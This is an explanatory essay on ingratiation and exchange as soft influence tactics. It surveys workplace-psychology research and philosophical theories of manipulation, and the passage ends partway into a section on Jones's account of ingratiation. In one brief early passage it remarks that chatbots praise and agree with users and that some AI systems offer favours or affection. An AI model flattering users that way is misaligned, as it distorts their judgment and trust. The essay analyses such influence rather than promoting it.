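# Ingratiation and Exchange: When Soft Influence Tactics Are Manipulative

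## How researchers came to call some influence tactics soft

An influence tactic is a way one party, the influencer, tries to get another, the target, to do, believe or feel something. Organizational psychologists have catalogued these tactics since about 1980, mostly in offices, and commonly sort them into two groups. Hard tactics, such as threats and appeals to rank, make the target worse off for refusing. Soft tactics, such as praise, favours and invitations to help with a plan, work through liking, goodwill or involvement and supposedly leave the target free to refuse.

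Ingratiation and exchange are both soft influence tactics, but either can become manipulation. Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make the target like the influencer, often through flattery or agreement. Exchange is offering something the target wants in return for compliance. Manipulation is a disputed term for influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that works by trickery, concealment or exploited weakness. Because soft tactics apply so little pressure, it is easy to presume that they are legitimate, meaning that the target has no moral complaint against them. The issue now also arises with AI, since chatbots praise and agree with their users and some AI systems offer favours, confidences or affection. How far the label "soft" is evidence of legitimacy depends on what psychologists were measuring when they chose it.

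### From 370 anecdotes to a questionnaire

Modern research on influence tactics began with David Kipnis, Stuart Schmidt and Ian Wilkinson in 1980. Earlier work had concentrated on how leaders influence subordinates. The three researchers wanted to know how people actually influence bosses and colleagues as well, without relying on what they called "armchair speculations". According to *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective* (Mullaney, 2011), they asked 165 graduate business students to describe times they had successfully influenced someone at work. They identified 370 tactics in these accounts and grouped them into 14 categories.

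They then turned the coded stories into a 58-item survey, asked people how often they used each tactic, and ran a factor analysis, which groups items by how closely their answers rise and fall together. The analysis produced eight types of tactic: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange of benefits, upward appeal (getting support from higher levels), blocking (stopping the target from doing something) and coalitions (enlisting other people).

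This procedure did not address ethics. The students described successful attempts at influence from the influencer's point of view. Kipnis and Schmidt introduced the labels in 1985, when they sorted their tactics into three strategies, hard (assertiveness), soft (friendliness and ingratiation) and rational (reasoning and exchange). According to Mullaney, the early groupings followed how tactics happened to cluster in the data, and later explanations of the clusters disagreed with one another.

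In 1990 Chester Schriesheim and Timothy Hinkin cut sanctions and blocking from the Kipnis questionnaire after a review found weaknesses in its content and factor structure. The same year, Gary Yukl and Cecilia Falbe wrote a new questionnaire that added four behaviours from the literature on leadership and power: consultation, inspirational appeals, personal appeals and legitimating (showing that one has the authority to make a request). They also collected reports from the people being influenced. Their work led to the Influence Behavior Questionnaire, which became the usual way to ask subordinates which tactics their bosses use on them.

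The shift to the target's view matters because influencers and targets often disagree about what took place. Mullaney cites a study by Gerhard Blickle in which their reports of ingratiation correlated at only .21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for rational persuasion (.18) and pressure (.17) were slightly lower. A questionnaire that targets fill in therefore records the influence they noticed, which for flattery may be much less than the influence they received.

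### The standard definitions

Yukl's list eventually grew to 11 tactics. Most later researchers use the definitions in *Power and Influence in Leadership* (Yukl, 2013). The table lists these definitions with workplace examples as illustrations.

| Tactic | What the influencer does | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Uses logical argument and factual evidence to show that a request is feasible and serves important task objectives | An engineer shows her manager two years of failure data to win approval for a new supplier |
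| Consultation | Encourages the target to suggest improvements or help plan something that needs the target's support | A ward manager asks the nurses to help design the rota he needs them to accept |
| Ingratiation | Praises or flatters the target before or during the attempt, or expresses confidence that the target can manage a difficult request | A team leader tells an analyst that nobody writes clearer reports, then asks for one by Friday |
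| Exchange | Offers an incentive or a swap of favours, or signals willingness to reciprocate later | A colleague offers to cover a weekend shift in return for help with an audit |
| Pressure | Makes demands or threats, checks frequently, or issues persistent reminders | A supervisor asks twice a day whether the form is finished and mentions the coming appraisal |

Yukl uses "consultation" narrowly, to mean that the target helps decide how to reach an objective the influencer has already chosen, but not what the objective is. The definition of ingratiation doesn't require the praise to be true. The team leader in the table may sincerely admire the analyst's reports or may never have opened one, and a researcher would code both cases as the same tactic. Yukl does say that ingratiation works better when the target perceives it as sincere, but this concerns only its effectiveness, and a skilled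 flatterer can seem sincere.

### What "soft" is supposed to mean

Researchers have distinguished hard tactics from soft ones by at least three criteria, often without separating them: how much force the tactic applies, how free it leaves the target to refuse, and what kind of power the influencer uses.

Bennett Tepper and Schriesheim ranked tactics by "strength", the degree to which a tactic takes control of the situation and compels the target to comply. As Mullaney reports it, their order ran from friendliness, the weakest, through showing the target what to do, offering an exchange, reasoning, upward appeal and coalitions to threats and punishments. Exchange therefore ranked as softer than reasoning. In 1999 van Knippenberg, van Eijbergen and Wilke had independent raters judge tactics on two scales, hard against soft and friendly against unfriendly. The raters judged assertiveness, blocking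 and coalitions hard and unfriendly, and reasoning, ingratiation and exchange soft and friendly. Because the two judgments matched so closely, the raters may have been responding in part to a pleasant tone.

Later writers mostly settled on freedom to refuse as the criterion for calling a tactic soft. This freedom is central to the psychologist Jan Bruins's Power Use Model. He held that influencers choose tactics mainly by how much room the tactics leave the target to yield or resist. The definition is also used well beyond psychology. Nebraska Extension (2007) repeats it almost unchanged in a guide that also covers community and volunteer leaders.

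Yukl counts polite, persistent reminders as a soft form of pressure, so one tactic can apply more or less force. Less force usually leaves the target freer to refuse, but not always. An offer made without any force can be very hard to turn down for someone who badly needs what is offered. A target who does not realize that someone is trying to influence her is also free to refuse only in a limited sense. The analyst can decline to write the report, but if she takes false praise for an honest opinion, she cannot choose to keep it from affecting her judgment.

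The remaining criterion is the influencer's source of power. Positional power comes with a post and includes authority and control over rewards and punishments, while personal power comes from expertise or from the affection and admiration of others. According to Mullaney, Falbe and Yukl (1992) used this distinction in *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, classing tactics that use positional power as hard and those that use personal power as soft. Yukl considers personal power less open to misuse because a leader who acts against followers' interests quickly loses it, although he adds that the potential for corruption remains. This argument assumes that followers can see what the leader is doing, and flattery and charm can delay that discovery.

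None of these criteria covers whether the influencer tells the truth or cares what happens to the target. In *Effects of Influence Tactics and Power Bases on Group Problem Solving*, Klocke distinguishes restricting people's freedom from ignoring their interests, the variable these criteria omit, but he uses "hard" and "soft" only for freedom. His scheme pairs restricting freedom with ignoring interests, and respecting freedom with considering interests, though in practice an influencer can do one without the other. A salesman who charms a pensioner into a bad investment ignores her interests while leaving her entirely free to say no.

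### A moral contrast inside the definition

In summarizing Falbe and Yukl, Mullaney also writes that hard tactics tend to be used in an "impersonal and manipulative way", whereas soft tactics promote the sharing of power. That phrase presents a moral judgment as a description. If being manipulative is part of what makes a tactic hard, then a soft tactic can hardly be manipulative, and calling flattery soft settles whether it is manipulative before anyone has looked at a case.

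It is odd to class manipulation with threats. A threat is normally open, because the target knows what the influencer wants and what will happen if they refuse. Concealment is usually not what makes it wrong. An insincere compliment timed to precede a request fits the ordinary sense of "manipulation" much better.

In 1986 Miriam Erez and two colleagues factor-analysed the Kipnis items again, using reports from influencers and targets, and found nine factors. Mullaney lists one of them as "ingratiation/manipulation", which, like exchange, is among the weaker tactics, those that depend more on the target's acquiescence. Targets were more likely than influencers to describe such tactics. In his 2013 chapter, Yukl warns that ingratiation may seem manipulative when it comes just before a request, and states that an influencer can use any tactic unethically. That view is more defensible than a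 clear moral divide between hard and soft tactics, and it implies that the two labels have no moral significance.

### Why exchange keeps changing category

Researchers have consistently classed ingratiation as soft, but they have disagreed about exchange. Kipnis and Schmidt called exchange rational in 1985. Mullaney lists Falbe and Yukl's 1992 scheme among those that count it as hard. In 1997 Steven Farmer and colleagues argued that it could be hard, soft or rational depending on context, and classed it as soft for attempts to influence a boss. In 2002 McFarland, Ryan and Kriska classed it as neither hard nor soft, without explaining what else it might be. Nebraska Extension lists exchange among the hard tactics, directly after defining hardness as a lack of freedom to resist. Yukl mentions it together with pressure and coalitions when he describes how influencers escalate against a target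 who keeps resisting.

Exchange is sometimes classed as soft and sometimes as hard, largely because researchers apply different criteria. It is soft if the test is force, since an offer compels nobody, but often hard if the test is power, since a manager can offer a bonus or a better schedule only because the post carries authority over them. If the test is freedom, the answer depends on the offer. Someone who declines a colleague's proposal to swap shifts is in the same position as before, while a subordinate who turns down the boss's offer may wonder what the consequences will be.

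Mullaney tried to settle the matter statistically. He pooled 16 studies in which 1,774 subordinates had rated their bosses on nine tactics, and tested five ways of grouping the tactics. He had argued in advance that exchange belonged with the soft tactics, because an influencer who offers a trade concedes that compliance cannot simply be commanded and requires something in return. He judged a two-factor model best. Pressure, legitimating and coalitions formed the hard factor, and the other six tactics, including exchange, formed the soft one.

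His preferred model fitted the data only slightly better than a rival that treated exchange as a hard tactic. On one common measure of misfit, where lower is better and values under .08 count as acceptable, his model scored .086 and the rival .090. Exchange also fitted well in either group. Its loading, which expresses how strongly a tactic goes with its factor, was .73 on the soft factor in his model and .78 on the hard factor in the rival. This is because subordinates' ratings of exchange correlated about equally with ingratiation, a soft tactic (.51), and coalitions, a hard one (.53). A third model, which paired exchange with rational persuasion as Kipnis and Schmidt had done, scored slightly better than his at .083, but its rational and soft factors turned out to be statistically indistinguishable.

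Even the two surviving factors were strongly correlated (.72), so bosses whom subordinates rated high on soft tactics tended to get high ratings on hard ones too. Mullaney attributes this to influencers often combining the two kinds. Kapoutsis (2010) remarked that researchers had given surprisingly little attention to such combinations.

An analysis of this type can show only which tactics the same bosses seem to use, as their subordinates remember it. Mullaney names his factors "autonomy-reinforcing" and "autonomy-threatening", but no item in the analysis measured how free the subordinates were or felt. His names are a theory about why the ratings cluster, and the theory is plausible for pressure. Ingratiation has a high loading of .80 on the soft factor, but this shows only that bosses who praise also tend to consult, inspire and explain.

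### What the outcome studies measured

Soft tactics owe most of their good reputation to research on results, which sorts a target's response into three kinds. In commitment, the target inwardly agrees with the request and puts real effort into carrying it out. In compliance, the target does what was asked, but without enthusiasm and with minimal effort. In resistance, the target opposes the request by refusing openly, delaying or pretending to go along.

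Falbe and Yukl took incidents that targets had described, coded the influencer's behaviour into nine tactics and classified the outcome of each incident. Inspirational appeals and consultation were the most effective tactics, and pressure, legitimating and coalitions were the least effective. The Open Education Alberta textbook chapter *What is Influence?* includes figures adapted from their article.

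| Tactic | Commitment | Compliance | Resistance | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeals | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Consultation | 55% | 27% | 18% | 2% |
| Exchange | 42% | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| Personal appeals | 42% | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| Ingratiation | 31% | 28% | 41% | 6% |
| Rational persuasion | 23% | 30% | 47% | 54% |
| Coalitions | 3% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Pressure | 3% | 41% | 56% | 6% |
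| Legitimating | 0% | 56% | 44% | 13% |

The rows for exchange and personal appeals are identical in every column. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, so the figures for exchange deserve little weight until someone checks them against the article. The 90 per cent figure for inspirational appeals also calls for caution, because that tactic made up only 2 per cent of use.

Targets resisted ingratiation 41 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they resisted legitimating, which is a hard tactic. But ingratiation produced commitment 31 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for pressure. Part of that gap may come from when people use each tactic. Yukl reports that influencers tend to use ingratiation in a first request and pressure after a delay, so they use pressure on more targets who have already said no.

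Ingratiation also has a moderately good record in larger reviews. In 2003 Chad Higgins, Timothy Judge and Gerald Ferris pooled earlier studies and found that ingratiation and rationality had positive effects on work outcomes. *How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017) combined 49 samples totaling 8,987 people and examined task and relationship outcomes separately for all 11 tactics on Yukl's list. Ingratiation, consultation, rational persuasion, inspirational appeals, collaboration (offering help with the request) and apprising (explaining how the target will benefit) were associated with better outcomes of both kinds, and pressure with worse ones. Exchange was in neither group. Only rational persuasion had a positive relationship with outcomes regardless of the direction of influence, the setting or the method of measurement, so the benefit of ingratiation depends on circumstances.

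All of these numbers measure effectiveness, not legitimacy, and for ingratiation the two may even diverge. Suppose the team leader's praise is false and the analyst, delighted, gives up her weekend to write an excellent report. A researcher would code the outcome as commitment, the best result on the scale. If she had seen through the praise and refused, the researcher would have coded it as resistance. Flattery therefore scores higher when the target doesn't detect it, and it then receives the same score as persuasion by good evidence.

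At least one researcher asked about propriety separately. Bhatnagar (1987), in *Evaluation of Managerial Influence Tactics*, surveyed 144 bank managers to find out, among other things, whether the appropriateness of a tactic and its effectiveness are two different judgments. The managers rated many more tactics as highly appropriate and effective for use on subordinates than on superiors. How acceptable they found a tactic therefore depended partly on the target's rank, and neither the tactic's force nor its honesty would explain that difference.

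## What makes influence manipulative, and whether soft tactics escape it

Psychologists who classify influence tactics have mostly left "manipulation" undefined, and philosophers began publishing papers on the concept only in the 1970s. Much influence, including most soft tactics, is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but few philosophers think that all of it is manipulation. For example, someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is neither threatening the panel nor giving it reasons. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen points out in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) that people would normally just call this dressing appropriately.

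Charm is a harder case. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her by argument. The first of ten things he might try next is charming her until she wants to please him. Charm is a standard soft tactic, closely related to ingratiation, and some uses of it are more innocent than others. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to help him move house. He may find her dull and fake his warmth, or he may like her a great deal and show her more warmth than usual because he needs a driver. An account of manipulation ought to separate these two cases or explain why the difference doesn't matter.

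### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This explains why manipulation seems to undermine reasoning, since nobody can weigh an influence she hasn't noticed. The account works well for misdirection and for choices framed to exploit a bias. It also works for the version of Irving who fakes his warmth, provided Tonya can't easily see through him.

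Defining manipulation as hidden influence works badly for influence that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. Some philosophers have responded by placing the secrecy in the intention behind the influence instead. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that they can plausibly deny the real ones. But the nagging teenager's intention is plain too, and it isn't obvious that nagging works only when the teenager could deny that intention.

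Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, adds open cases that are closer to charm. Dan, who feels lazy, says that a maths problem is too hard for him and tells John that he will surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for such praise, but it works on him anyway. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors, who know perfectly well why the representatives are there. Because the companies keep paying for this practice, Cohen infers that it works.

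Bělohrad answers that influence which succeeds in full view must be coercion. Cohen shows that this has absurd results. An adulterer could escape all blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him, and a couple who knowingly play such games would be coercing each other. Openness also tends to increase the target's control, so a seduction that coerces when open ought to coerce even more when hidden. These replies are convincing, and they imply that a person can see through flattery and still give in to it without being coerced.

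Trickery accounts instead define manipulation by what the influencer tries to put into the target's mind. In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand. On this view, deception is a special case of manipulation. Claudia Mills had similarly proposed that the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Anne Barnhill later added that the result is typically not in the target's self-interest.

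These philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a belief or reason is faulty. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own standards, while others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. On Noggle's account, a boss who sincerely overrates an analyst and praises her accordingly gives her a false belief but doesn't manipulate her.

Fake warmth is an easy case for a trickery theorist, because Tonya ends up with a false belief about Irving. Sincere warmth is a harder case, because she likes a likeable man who likes her back, and it is sensible to want to help a friend move house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups charm offensives with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, as tactics that seem manipulative although they don't appear to involve a trick. A trickery theorist could reply that Irving makes Tonya pay too much attention to their friendship and too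 little to her own plans. But that reply requires a standard for how much attention a friendship deserves, because without one any kindness before a request becomes suspect.

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen describes a man who is influenced without any faulty belief, desire or emotion. A beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father, whose hand is already in his pocket and whose children are watching. The father would have walked past the beggar in the street a minute earlier, but now he gives. The gift fits his values, and he wants to set his children an example. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him. That intuition is less secure than Cohen suggests, since one could also say that the beggar picked a good moment, as any competent fundraiser would. If Cohen is right, however, manipulation doesn't require a fault in the target's beliefs, desires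 or emotions.

### Pressure, and indifference to reasons

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent. They described a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could refuse, but it would be awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King classed such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

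This account fits nagging and emotional blackmail, which trickery accounts handle badly. It can also cover charm if someone who wants to please the charmer loses something by refusing him. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* lists charming among the "pressuring tactics" that trickery can't easily explain. Still, it is a stretch to call charm pressure, since Tonya loses almost nothing by saying no if Irving is good-natured.

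Manipulation can work without pressure, and misdirection is the clearest example. A salesman who keeps a buyer's eyes away from the rust on a car puts no pressure on the buyer. For this reason, most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim that only some manipulation works through pressure. In 1978 Joel Rudinow made a still more cautious claim, that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Without such a restriction, every firm deadline would count as manipulation.

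The pressure account may also lie behind Mullaney's description of hard tactics as "manipulative", since it makes manipulation a matter of force.

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. An honest persuader uses a method because it helps the other person see good reasons, and would choose a different one if it didn't. A manipulator uses whatever works, and even if the method reveals good reasons, that isn't ultimately why the manipulator chose it. Klenk calls this negligence and compares it to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A method doesn't have to be an argument to reveal reasons, since a picture or a show of feeling may also help someone see what matters.

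This account has the advantage of covering manipulation by good arguments. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of James, who will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated Jacques without pressuring him or interfering with his reasoning. If even rational persuasion can be manipulative, it would be surprising if flattery never were.

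According to Klenk, Irving manipulates Tonya if he would have charmed her whether or not the charm helped her see a reason to spend her Saturday helping him move. This can be true even if Irving sincerely likes her, because he can like her without caring how she makes up her mind. He also doesn't need a plan to mislead her. Klenk thinks people who sulk or charm out of a need to get their way can manipulate without realizing it. That possibility is also relevant to chatbots, whose intentions are unclear.

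However, much harmless behaviour is careless in this sense. Friends banter and lovers flirt without considering whether they are revealing reasons. Cohen raises a similar problem for a definition of Gorin's, under which any method that doesn't reliably track reasons can be manipulative. A friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a bad day would then qualify. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents manipulate, often legitimately, and says that manipulation is wrong only where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. His position is consistent, but it means that showing a tactic to be manipulative no longer shows that anything is wrong with it. That depends on the norms, which he describes only briefly.

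### Mistakes, or no definition at all

Noggle has since tried to give a single account of trickery and pressure. His book *Manipulation* (2025) treats flattery and charm offensives as ordinary manipulation, along with gaslighting and emotional blackmail. On his new account, the manipulator in each case gets the target to make a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while in pressure it is an akratic choice, one the target makes against her own better judgment. If Tonya thinks she should keep her Saturday free but goes along because she can't bear to disappoint Irving, she has made the second kind of mistake, even if his warmth is sincere.

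That is an improvement on the 1996 account, but it covers charm only when the charmed person acts against her judgment or comes to hold a faulty attitude. Tonya might decide that an afternoon with Irving is worth more than what she had planned. An example of Barnhill's, which Cohen retells, shows the problem more clearly. Two parents are deciding together where the family will travel. One wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The reluctant parent has been outmanoeuvred, but correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them.

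Noggle could say that the keen parent manipulated the situation rather than the person. Many philosophers draw this distinction, but it is hard to maintain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who threatens to end a friendship also changes the target's options, and that seems to interfere with her decision as directly as a lie. Critics have also questioned whether mistakes can explain what is bad about manipulation, since victims of manipulation often feel violated, while people make mistakes all the time without feeling that way.

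In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the failure of so many definitions, arguing that manipulation is a cluster concept. Its instances resemble clear cases to varying degrees, but no single feature is common to them all. Cohen's central metaphor is operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better the more an influence gets inside the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, stays hidden, affects her in unwanted ways and departs from what people would expect in the circumstances. On this view, Irving's fake warmth would be a fairly clear case of manipulation and his sincere warmth a doubtful one, with no sharp boundary between them.

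Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly as manipulation, and he thinks social life depends on this kind of influence. His theory is hard to refute by counterexample because it has no strict criteria. A better objection is that people usually call an influence manipulative to criticize it, and Cohen's broad use of the word loses that meaning.

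Cohen's approach also gives uncertain guidance. In *An Elusive Concept*, he counts a big smile for a grouchy landlord among the manipulations of an ordinary morning, but later in the same chapter he uses a smile for a clerk as an example of influence that normally isn't manipulative. The difference may be that the tenant is trying to stay on the landlord's good side, but the customer is also smiling to get better service.

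The debate continues in an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, which De Marco and Davies introduce in *Manipulation*. The exchange is scheduled for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with commentaries by four other philosophers due in March 2027. Barnhill has suggested that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is a sensible approach to soft tactics, because an influence that applies hardly any force can still involve secrecy, false impressions, exploited weaknesses and indifference to the target's reasons.

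### The argument from soft to legitimate

People who presume that soft tactics are legitimate seldom spell out why. The most natural argument has three premises:

1. Soft tactics leave the target free to refuse.
2. Influence that leaves her free to refuse respects her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her life by her own judgment.
3. Influence that respects her autonomy is legitimate.

If all three are true, soft tactics are legitimate. Premise 1 is open to doubt, even though it is close to the usual definition of a soft tactic. Researchers classify tactics by type, so praise counts as ingratiation and an offer counts as exchange, however hard it is to turn down. A small favour before a request can make someone feel indebted and uncomfortable saying no. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The gifts seem designed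 to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. The father in the chocolate shop can refuse the beggar only in front of his children. Nobody has threatened any of these people, but refusing or ignoring the influence would still be unpleasant for them.

A defender of the argument could say that a tactic that makes refusal hard isn't soft. But then we would have to examine each instance of ingratiation or exchange before calling it soft, and the argument could no longer be used to defend either tactic as a class. Alternatively, the defender could say that "free to refuse" means only that nobody has coerced the target. Most flattery and favours would pass this test, since even the openly seduced adulterer is responsible for what he does. But premise 2 would then be much harder to believe, because it would imply that anything short of coercion respects autonomy.

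The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In an example from Gorin, Ms. Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't threatening her life. Her doctor considers the treatment futile and doesn't intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do. She decides that the risk is too great and turns the treatment down, still thinking well of him.

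Everything the doctor said was true, and he applied no pressure. Ms. Jackson used the freedom that soft tactics are supposed to preserve. But she believes that no effort to extend her life is futile, so by her own values she probably chose wrongly. The analyst who mistakes false praise for an honest opinion is in a similar position.

Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy in this way. The manipulator usually depends on the target to make a choice, and so doesn't take the choice away. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false information makes people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy in at least one ordinary sense.

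Even if Buss is right, however, the argument for soft tactics fails. She accepts that manipulation is sometimes wrong, but thinks its wrongness has relatively little to do with autonomy. If so, premise 2 may still be true, but premise 3 is false, because influence can respect a person's autonomy and still wrong them.

Some of the earlier examples also support this. Jacques reasoned well, but he surely had a complaint against a cousin who argued him into suicide for money. Cohen gives a milder case. David is interested in a friend of Dina's, and Dina is interested in David. He seeks Dina out and tells her about people at a party who could help her career, hoping that she will bring her friend. The advice is good and Dina is free to ignore it, but she might reasonably resent him for using her. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship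 between the two people, and this seems to describe what David does.

Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that wrongful cases always infringe some other right. If she is right, we should look at what the influencer owes the target rather than at the tactic. But it is not easy to say which of Dina's rights David has infringed.

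Premise 3 also leaves out everyone but the target. A doctor who enjoys a sales representative's charm may have no complaint about it, but a patient who receives that company's drug instead of a better one does. The clearest case is a bribe, such as a developer politely offering a planning officer money for a permit. The officer is free to refuse and isn't deceived, but the deal wrongs the public. If "legitimate" means only that the target has no complaint, such cases don't refute premise 3, but they show that influence can be legitimate in that sense and still be seriously wrong.

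The argument is partly right. If the target really would lose little by refusing, she can't complain that anyone forced her. This counts in favour of soft tactics, but it answers only one of the complaints she might have.

### Soft or hard, manipulative or not

Since force and manipulation are different things, they can occur in any combination. The table gives one example of each.

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
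|---|---|---|
| Soft | A team leader praises a report he hasn't read so that the analyst will agree to write another | A colleague openly offers to cover a weekend shift in return for help with an audit |
| Hard | A husband tells his wife to eat the lunch he cooked or he will hurt himself | A fire officer with legal authority orders everyone out of a burning building |

The example of the husband comes from Klenk, who calls him Mark and describes him as a horrible cook. Mark hides nothing about what he wants, and his threat works through his wife's concern for him. The fire officer's order is just as hard, since anyone who disobeys may face a penalty. But the officer has the authority he claims and gives the real reason for the order, so it is legitimate and the people in the building have no grounds for complaint.

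The right-hand column includes some illegitimate influence. A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint belongs in the same cell as the fire officer, because an open threat of violence is coercion rather than manipulation. Some influence in the left-hand column is also acceptable. A footballer who feints to one side tricks an opponent, but the opponent agreed to play a game that involves feinting. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb may be justified because lives are at stake.

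The philosopher Marcia Baron has defended the view that manipulation is presumptively wrong. She allows that some settings, such as games, cancel the presumption, and that in other cases stronger reasons outweigh the wrong. Her view fits both examples. It also implies that once a soft tactic is shown to be manipulative, the influencer must justify using it.

### What the users of a tactic are like

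Psychologists have also studied what kinds of people use soft and hard tactics. In *The Dark Triad at work*, Jonason, Slomski and Partyka (2012) surveyed 419 people who had held a job in the past year. About two-thirds were psychology students, and the average age was 23. The "Dark Triad" consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). Participants rated how well statements about these traits described them and how often they used each of 16 tactics at work.

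The researchers averaged ten tactics into a soft index, which included charm, compliments, ingratiation, exchange of favours and promises of reward. The hard index had four items: threat of punishment, threat of appeal, manipulation of the person and manipulation of the situation. The table shows how strongly some of the ratings correlated with each trait.

| Tactic | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
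|---|---|---|---|
| Soft index | .42 | .29 | .33 |
| Hard index | .64 | .53 | .40 |
| Manipulation of the person | .63 | .49 | .39 |
| Manipulation of the situation | .61 | .46 | .39 |
| Threat of punishment | .22 | .31 | .17 |
| Threat of appeal | .30 | .32 | .19 |
| Charm | .39 | .17 | .32 |
| Compliments | .23 | .08 | .19 |
| Exchange of favours | .23 | .19 | .10 |
| Logic or reason | .10 | .17 | .11 |

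Machiavellianism correlated .64 with the hard index and only .42 with the soft one, but this is weak evidence that manipulative people prefer hard tactics, because half of the hard index consists of questions about manipulation. Jonason and colleagues define hard tactics as forcing one's will on others, which manipulation doesn't clearly do. The trait questionnaire also asked people whether they had used deceit or lied to get their way. Someone who admits to this will probably also admit to manipulating people at work, so part of the correlation comes from asking much the same question twice. The two items that plainly involve force, the threats, correlated less with Machiavellianism (.22 and .30) than charm did (.39).

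The three traits overlap, so the researchers ran a further analysis to separate their effects. Machiavellianism still predicted the use of both soft and hard tactics, but psychopathy now predicted only hard tactics and narcissism only soft ones.

Jensen, Patryluk and colleagues (2022), in *How Dark Personalities Gain Workplace Influence*, repeated the research in two studies, adding a newer measure of the traits. They confirmed much of the earlier work, but found that Machiavellianism was associated only with hard tactics. Psychopathy was also associated only with hard tactics, and narcissism with both hard and soft ones. People high in psychopathy used more threats and punishment and less charm than people high in Machiavellianism. The link between Machiavellianism and soft tactics in general is therefore uncertain.

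Even a firm link between soft tactics and traits such as psychopathy wouldn't show that the tactics are manipulative. In the 2012 study, psychopathy correlated .17 with the use of logic or reason, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for the other traits, but that doesn't make giving reasons manipulative. The correlation of .23 between Machiavellianism and compliments is also small, since it means the trait accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how often people said they used compliments.

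The researchers asked how often people used a tactic, not how they used it in a particular case. A Machiavellian manager may praise a report because it is excellent, and a kind but timid employee may flatter the boss insincerely. Only the employee's praise misleads, although the manager has the worse character. For the same reason, the failure to find a link between Machiavellianism and soft tactics in 2022 doesn't show that flattery isn't manipulative. Even if every Machiavellian preferred threats, the timid employee's flattery would still give the boss a false opinion of himself.

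## Ingratiation: flattery and agreement used to win liking

The timid employee who flatters his boss is a typical ingratiator, a person with little power who wants something from someone with more. The social psychologist Edward Jones began the modern study of this behaviour with his book *Ingratiation* (1964). *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977) quotes the book's opening pages, which define ingratiation as behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". Jones considered this too broad, since it would cover anyone who combs his hair before a party. Later researchers usually quote a narrower definition, that ingratiation is strategic behaviour "illicitly designed" to influence how attractive a particular person finds one's personal qualities.

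### What "illicitly" adds

Jones recognized that people sometimes feel justified in ingratiating themselves, so "illicitly" can't simply mean "wrongly". He seems to have meant that ingratiators break the unspoken rules of an encounter while appearing to follow them. Tulips explains how he illustrated this with three theories of social life.

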